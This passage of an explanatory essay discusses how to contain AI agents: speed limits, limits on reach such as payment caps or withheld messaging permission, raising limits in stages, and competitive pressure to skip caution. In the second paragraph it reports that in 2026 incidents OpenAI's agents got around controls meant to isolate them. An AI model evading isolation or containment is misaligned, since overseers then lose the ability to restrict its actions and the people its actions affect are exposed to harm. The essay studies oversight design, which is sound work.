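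A speed limit on the agent helps when evidence arrives at a rate that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If the loan program approves ten loans a day instead of 1,000, it approves 1,800 loans before the first defaults become known, instead of 180,000. When every action produces its own observation, as with the factory's orders, halving the agent's speed also halves the rate at which evidence arrives. The factory still loses £15,000 before the alarm, but over three days instead of a day and a half.

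A limit on reach works in both cases because it reduces the harm each action can do. The factory could cap what the program may pay for an order. An agent that handles text could work without permission to send messages, and one that controls machinery could run on a single production line. These limits work without detection as long as the agent can't get around them. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents did get around controls meant to isolate them.

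Slowing an agent down can create danger. Ma and colleagues note that a car that keeps waiting may avoid an immediate conflict but end up in a deadlock, or provoke other drivers into less predictable behaviour. A restricted agent also provides little evidence about what would happen without the restrictions. Engineers who remove all the limits at once after a year without problems are extrapolating from small actions to large ones.

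Engineers can instead raise the agent's limits in stages. If each stage doubles the limits, ten stages raise them about a thousandfold, and at each stage the engineers assume only that what held at the previous limits also holds at twice those limits. If some effect sets in suddenly, they encounter it at no more than double the largest limits they know to be safe. Each stage has to last long enough for the outcomes to arrive. If loan defaults take six months to show up, for example, ten stages would take five years.

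Few companies would wait five years if their competitors didn't. A developer that goes slowly puts itself at a disadvantage, and its limits bind only its own agents. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to its own soon. Agents built on those models may change markets, traffic or computer networks, and the slower developer's world model has to cope with those changes at whatever speed they come.
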